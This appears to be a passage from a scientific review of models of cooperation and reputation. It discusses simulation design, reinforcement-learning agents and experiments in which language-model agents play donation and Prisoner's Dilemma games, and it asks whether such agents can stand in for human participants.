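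Even a standard formula for converting payoffs to fitness can be misleading, because its effect depends on whether payoffs are averaged or summed over rounds. Suppose agents copy by the imitation formula with s = 1, and a neighbour earns 0.1 more per round. If agents compare average payoffs, they copy this neighbour with a probability of 52%. If they compare totals over 50 rounds, the probability is over 99%. Two papers with the same s can therefore differ greatly in how strongly selection acts.

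### Which strategies should the model include?

Modellers usually pick a few strategies by hand. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) argue that this can misrepresent the conditions for cooperation. In one example, agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperate, always defect or play tit-for-tat. A model limited to these three strategies modestly overestimates cooperation compared with one that includes every strategy based on the opponent's last move. Two of the three hand-picked strategies are cooperative, which gives cooperation an advantage when selection is weak.

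The usual set of unconditional helpers, defectors and discriminators is also biased towards cooperation, because it leaves out the paradoxical strategy of helping the bad and refusing the good. If opinions are public, nobody makes mistakes and all the strategies are equally common, then under simple standing three quarters of the agents are good and donors help in 58% of encounters. Adding the fourth strategy lowers the rate of helping to exactly 50%. The three-strategy model therefore starts with eight percentage points more cooperation before selection acts.

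García and Traulsen also recommend modelling the interaction explicitly and connecting the model to observed behaviour. For example, if agents can choose partners, the modeller has to decide what an agent earns when nobody chooses it. A model of the Hadza camps should reproduce the large differences between camps and the small differences within them, as well as the average contribution.

### A minimal crossed design

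The simulation with three shuffled networks, described above, can test every combination of local and global matching, information and imitation. A reasonable minimum is 400 agents with ten neighbours each on every network, all four strategies, b = 3, c = 1 and a 1% error rate. The modeller should run it under both image scoring and simple standing, because the effect of local matching differs between them.

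All eight combinations are necessary because the restrictions affect one another. Suppose cooperation came out as follows, with global imitation throughout:

| | Everyone hears | Only neighbours hear |
|---|---|---|
| Partners from anywhere | 60% | 20% |
| Partners are neighbours | 70% | 65% |

Restricting the news would then lower cooperation by 40 points under random matching but by only 5 among neighbours, so the average effect of 22.5 points would not describe either population.

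Besides the versions that separate direct from indirect reciprocity, the design needs these controls:

- A run without selection, in which agents copy regardless of payoff, shows how much cooperation comes from the choice of strategies and from chance.
- A run without discriminators shows what clusters of unconditional helpers achieve alone.
- A run with twice as many agents and the same number of neighbours shows whether population size matters in itself.
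- A run with private opinions shows whether the result depends on everyone agreeing.

A study should report the cooperation rate both for the encounters that take place and for random pairs, since a network can keep hostile agents apart. It should also report the chance that an agent's next partner knows of its last act, the share of pairs of observers who agree about a third agent, and the payoffs of the worst-off agents. Finally, it should report how often donors help good recipients and how often they help bad ones, to distinguish discriminators from unconditional helpers.

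The number of runs also matters, because many runs end with either almost full cooperation or almost none. If half of them end each way, the standard error of the average cooperation rate is about 22 percentage points with five runs, 11 with 20 and 5 with 100. It is better to report how many runs ended in cooperation, because an average of 50% would not describe any of them.

### Agents that learn from their own payoffs

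Artificial agents often learn from their own experience instead of copying others. In Q-learning, a common method, an agent estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes acts at random to explore.

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, let such agents choose partners for a Prisoner's Dilemma after seeing everyone's last action. The chosen agent could not refuse to play. When pairing was random, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. When they could choose, they went through several stages:

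1. At first they chose badly, so a good record brought no benefit and nearly everyone defected.
2. After about 2,500 training episodes, they had learned to find cooperators and exploit them.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, more agents refused to cooperate with defectors, and exploitation declined.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation.

The paper calls the winning strategy tit-for-tat, but in this report's terms the agents using it were discriminators using image scoring, because they saw their partner's last action towards anyone. They also had the usual problem with that rule, because an agent that punished a defector was less likely to be chosen in the next round, and unconditional cooperators earned more.

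The payoffs may have made the second stage easier for cooperators to survive. The game was a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, but with 1 added to each player's payoff, so an exploited cooperator earned 0 instead of losing 1. In an ordinary donation game, cooperators would lose payoff each time a defector chose them, and might learn to defect before others learned to protect them.

Reputations worked much less well without partner choice. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, paired ten Q-learners at random and had a central observer assign reputations by stern judging. Cooperation reached only about 40% when the benefit was ten times the cost. At five times the cost, stern judging was barely better than a rule that labelled everyone bad, although an evolutionary model predicts about 70% cooperation.

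These learners had to discover what the labels meant, so they could fail by settling on opposite conventions, like the separate communities in the model by Santos and colleagues. Fixing 20% of the agents as discriminators solved this problem and led the others to cooperate. Rewarding agents partly for how well their strategy would do against itself raised cooperation to as much as 75%, but agents sometimes still disagreed about what the labels meant.

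Cooperation was even harder to achieve when agents also had to learn which reputations to assign. It reached 80% only when half the population were fixed discriminators and the learners received the additional reward. The learners settled on image scoring about three quarters of the time, although stern judging is the more stable norm in theory.

### Does caring about the future solve the problem?

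*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* derives a condition under which learners keep discriminating under image scoring:

γq > c/b.

As before, q is the chance of knowing the recipient's reputation. The discount factor γ is how much an agent values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If b = 2c and everyone knows every reputation, γ must exceed 0.5. If q is 0.6, γ must exceed 0.83, and if q is below 0.5, no value of γ is high enough. When reputations are always known, all of the leading eight are stable under their own assessment rules if γ exceeds c/b.

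The ten Q-learners easily met this last condition, with γ = 0.99 and b = 5c, but still defected. Meeting it allows learners to keep cooperating but doesn't ensure that they start, and universal defection is also stable. In the image-scoring simulation of *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, agents always refused bad recipients and had to learn only how to treat good ones, so they didn't have to work out what the labels meant. However, the paper also reports that learners can move from universal defection to each of the leading eight.

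Chance can help learners escape from defection. Agents who update after only a few encounters sometimes see an unusually favourable sample and try cooperation for long enough to find that it benefits them. In a game with two equilibria, such escapes became exponentially rarer as the number of encounters between updates grew.

In network models, agents with fewer neighbours may also have fewer encounters between updates. In a public goods game with a degradable environment, agents on sparser networks learned to cooperate sooner, which the paper links to their smaller samples of encounters. A modeller who varies the number of neighbours should therefore keep the number of encounters per update constant. Otherwise, an effect of sampling may look like an effect of the network.

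Learners can even appear to cooperate without any mechanism. In a one-shot donation game, they can get stuck cooperating if their initial estimates are optimistic enough and they explore at a rate below 1 − √(c/b). This limit is 0.29 for b = 2c and 0.55 for b = 5c, well above the rate of 0.1 that the ten Q-learners used. Every experiment with learners therefore needs a control without reputations, run from both optimistic and pessimistic initial estimates.

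Exploration also acts as an implementation error. An agent that explores 10% of the time, choosing between two actions with equal probability, does the opposite of what it intends 5% of the time. Anastassacos and colleagues found that too little exploration kept agents from learning to cooperate, while too much reduced cooperation once they had learned it.

Few studies of learning agents restrict who receives information about other agents. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), partners meet at random, but information spreads over a social network, and agents learn how to assess one another. Mohtashemi and Mui studied the same combination of global matching and local information with fixed strategies. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), learners on a square lattice give more weight to their neighbours' payoffs when the neighbourhood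 has a good reputation. Because reputation changes what these learners value, cooperation can increase even if no agent rewards a good reputation.

### Language-model agents in donation games

A language-model agent receives the rules and some history as text and replies with a decision. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) placed 12 such agents in a donation game in which no two met twice. Donors gave up a share of their resources, and recipients received twice that amount. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents received the survivors' strategies as advice.

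Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not reliably among those running Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The variation between runs is more informative. Cooperation increased in three of the five Claude runs, and in those three the first generation had given 50% to 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation depends on initial generosity passing a threshold, but this pattern would appear by chance one time in ten even if initial generosity made no difference.

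Donors saw what the recipient had last given, what the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. When they saw only one step, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and disappeared among Gemini agents. In *CoopEval* (2026), a later benchmark for language-model agents, however, higher-order information about a partner's past slightly reduced cooperation. Reputation was also much less effective than repeated play with the same partner. Agents even cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history.

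The two results may differ because Vallinder and Hughes let strategies improve over generations, which gave agents time to find a use for the extra information. Either way, modellers should vary the length of the visible history separately from its order.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested public gossip with eight models. Partners never met again, and in the gossip condition each recipient posted a comment about the donor that everyone could read.

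| Model | Cooperation without gossip | With public gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

This is strong evidence that language-model agents can use third-party information, because direct reciprocity was impossible and six of the eight models never cooperated without gossip. However, the averages for Gemini and Qwen are uncertain, with standard errors of 22 and 24 percentage points over five runs. The experiment also compared no gossip with gossip that reached everyone, so we do not know whether gossip would work as well if it reached only some agents.

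The same paper includes a simulated market in which sellers choose the quality of their products. Agents again did better with public gossip than without it. But every buyer could read every comment, so the designer of an agent marketplace can learn little from the experiment about whether sellers need a reputation that follows them from one group of buyers to another.

### When agents choose their partners

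In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let 20 agents running GPT-4o mini form and cut links. In the full version, agents wrote down their opinions of others, gossiped, and used these opinions to decide which partners to keep. The table gives cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Cooperation |
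|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% |
| Neither | 9% |

Gossip added only three points to what agents achieved by recording their own encounters. Agents could meet the same partners again, so direct reciprocity and the freedom to leave bad partners may explain most of the effect. Agents without reputations could still form links, but they had no recorded opinions to guide their choice. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of choosing partners from the benefit of knowing how they behave. A version with reputations but random partners would separate the two.

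About 90% of the gossip in another of the paper's scenarios was positive. This could hinder partner choice, because a population that seldom passes on bad news may be slow to identify defectors.

### Can language models stand in for people on a network?

Some researchers use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) repeated Rand and colleagues' ring experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of people. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time, whatever the benefit of cooperation or the number of neighbours. GPT-4's cooperation varied with both, but in the treatment where people had cooperated more on a fixed ring than with changing partners, GPT-4 did the reverse.

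Other models also differ from humans in how they respond to shuffled partners. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human cooperation fell from 56% with fixed partners to 29% with shuffled ones. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions, Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Simulations with such agents could therefore misrepresent how random mixing affects human cooperation, even if the agents' overall cooperation rate was close to the human rate.

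In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) recreated the large Spanish experiment with nine open-weight models. They used the original networks and payoffs, and called the actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game. Cooperation varied widely between models. The researchers then focused on a Llama 4 model, which had come closest to the human results on the lattice.

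| Network | People, fixed | People, rewired | Llama 4, fixed | Llama 4, rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 37% | 29% | 29% | 24% |
| Uneven network | 41% | 32% | 31% | 36% |

Part of the agreement on the fixed lattice comes from choosing the model that best matched that condition, so the other three conditions are a fairer test. On the uneven network, people cooperated less in the later, rewired phase, but Llama 4 cooperated more when neighbours changed.

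The agents were also too alike. On the fixed lattice, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 percentage points among people but 7 among Llama agents. After defecting, Llama agents on the lattice responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Making 20% of the agents act at random improved some of the comparisons but did not correct these responses.

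*NetworkGames* (2025) places agents with assigned personalities on regular, small-world and scale-free graphs. The personalities add variety, but instructing agents to be generous or selfish may not reproduce how people respond to their neighbours. Researchers who use language models as substitutes for people should compare the models' conditional responses with human ones before changing the network.

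### Which evolutionary assumptions fail?

Imitation is often the wrong assumption for artificial agents. A Q-learner changes its behaviour in response to its own payoffs, and a language-model agent usually responds to the text in its context. Something like imitation can still occur when developers or users replace agents that perform badly, which is how Vallinder and Hughes interpret their generations. Developers can copy a successful prompt from anywhere, so global copying is probably more realistic in this case than copying from neighbours.

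Language-model agents don't have fixed strategies. When Zhu and colleagues told agents that the game would end after a known number of rounds, reasoning models mostly defected, even with gossip. When the game had no fixed end, the same models cooperated, and they cooperated more when future payoffs had more weight. An unconditional helper or a discriminator in an evolutionary model would behave the same way in both games. Researchers should therefore treat the stated length of the game as part of the model and vary it along with the network.

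Good and bad labels may be too simple for these agents, which can exchange reasons as well as verdicts. When Zhu and colleagues replaced written gossip with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless agents were told what the numbers meant. Even when told, several models did worse than with written gossip. The Q-learners had the same labelling problem, which ordinary language largely avoids.

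Agents still need a rule for judging a written reputation. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) finds that language models agree in approving of donors who help good recipients, but differ over donors who help bad ones. Simple standing and stern judging also differ on this second case, and the differences between models are large enough to change how much cooperation a population reaches. Before building a population, a modeller can ask each agent to judge the four basic cases several times to estimate its assessment rule and error rate.

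Most evolutionary models assume that observers err independently, but copies of one language model may all misread an ambiguous report in the same way. They would agree more often than independent observers, which helps to stabilise cooperation, but they could all condemn an innocent agent. Vallinder and Hughes used a single model in each population and expect mixed populations to be far more common in practice. A realistic test should therefore include both kinds of population, and measure separately how often agents agree and how often they are right.
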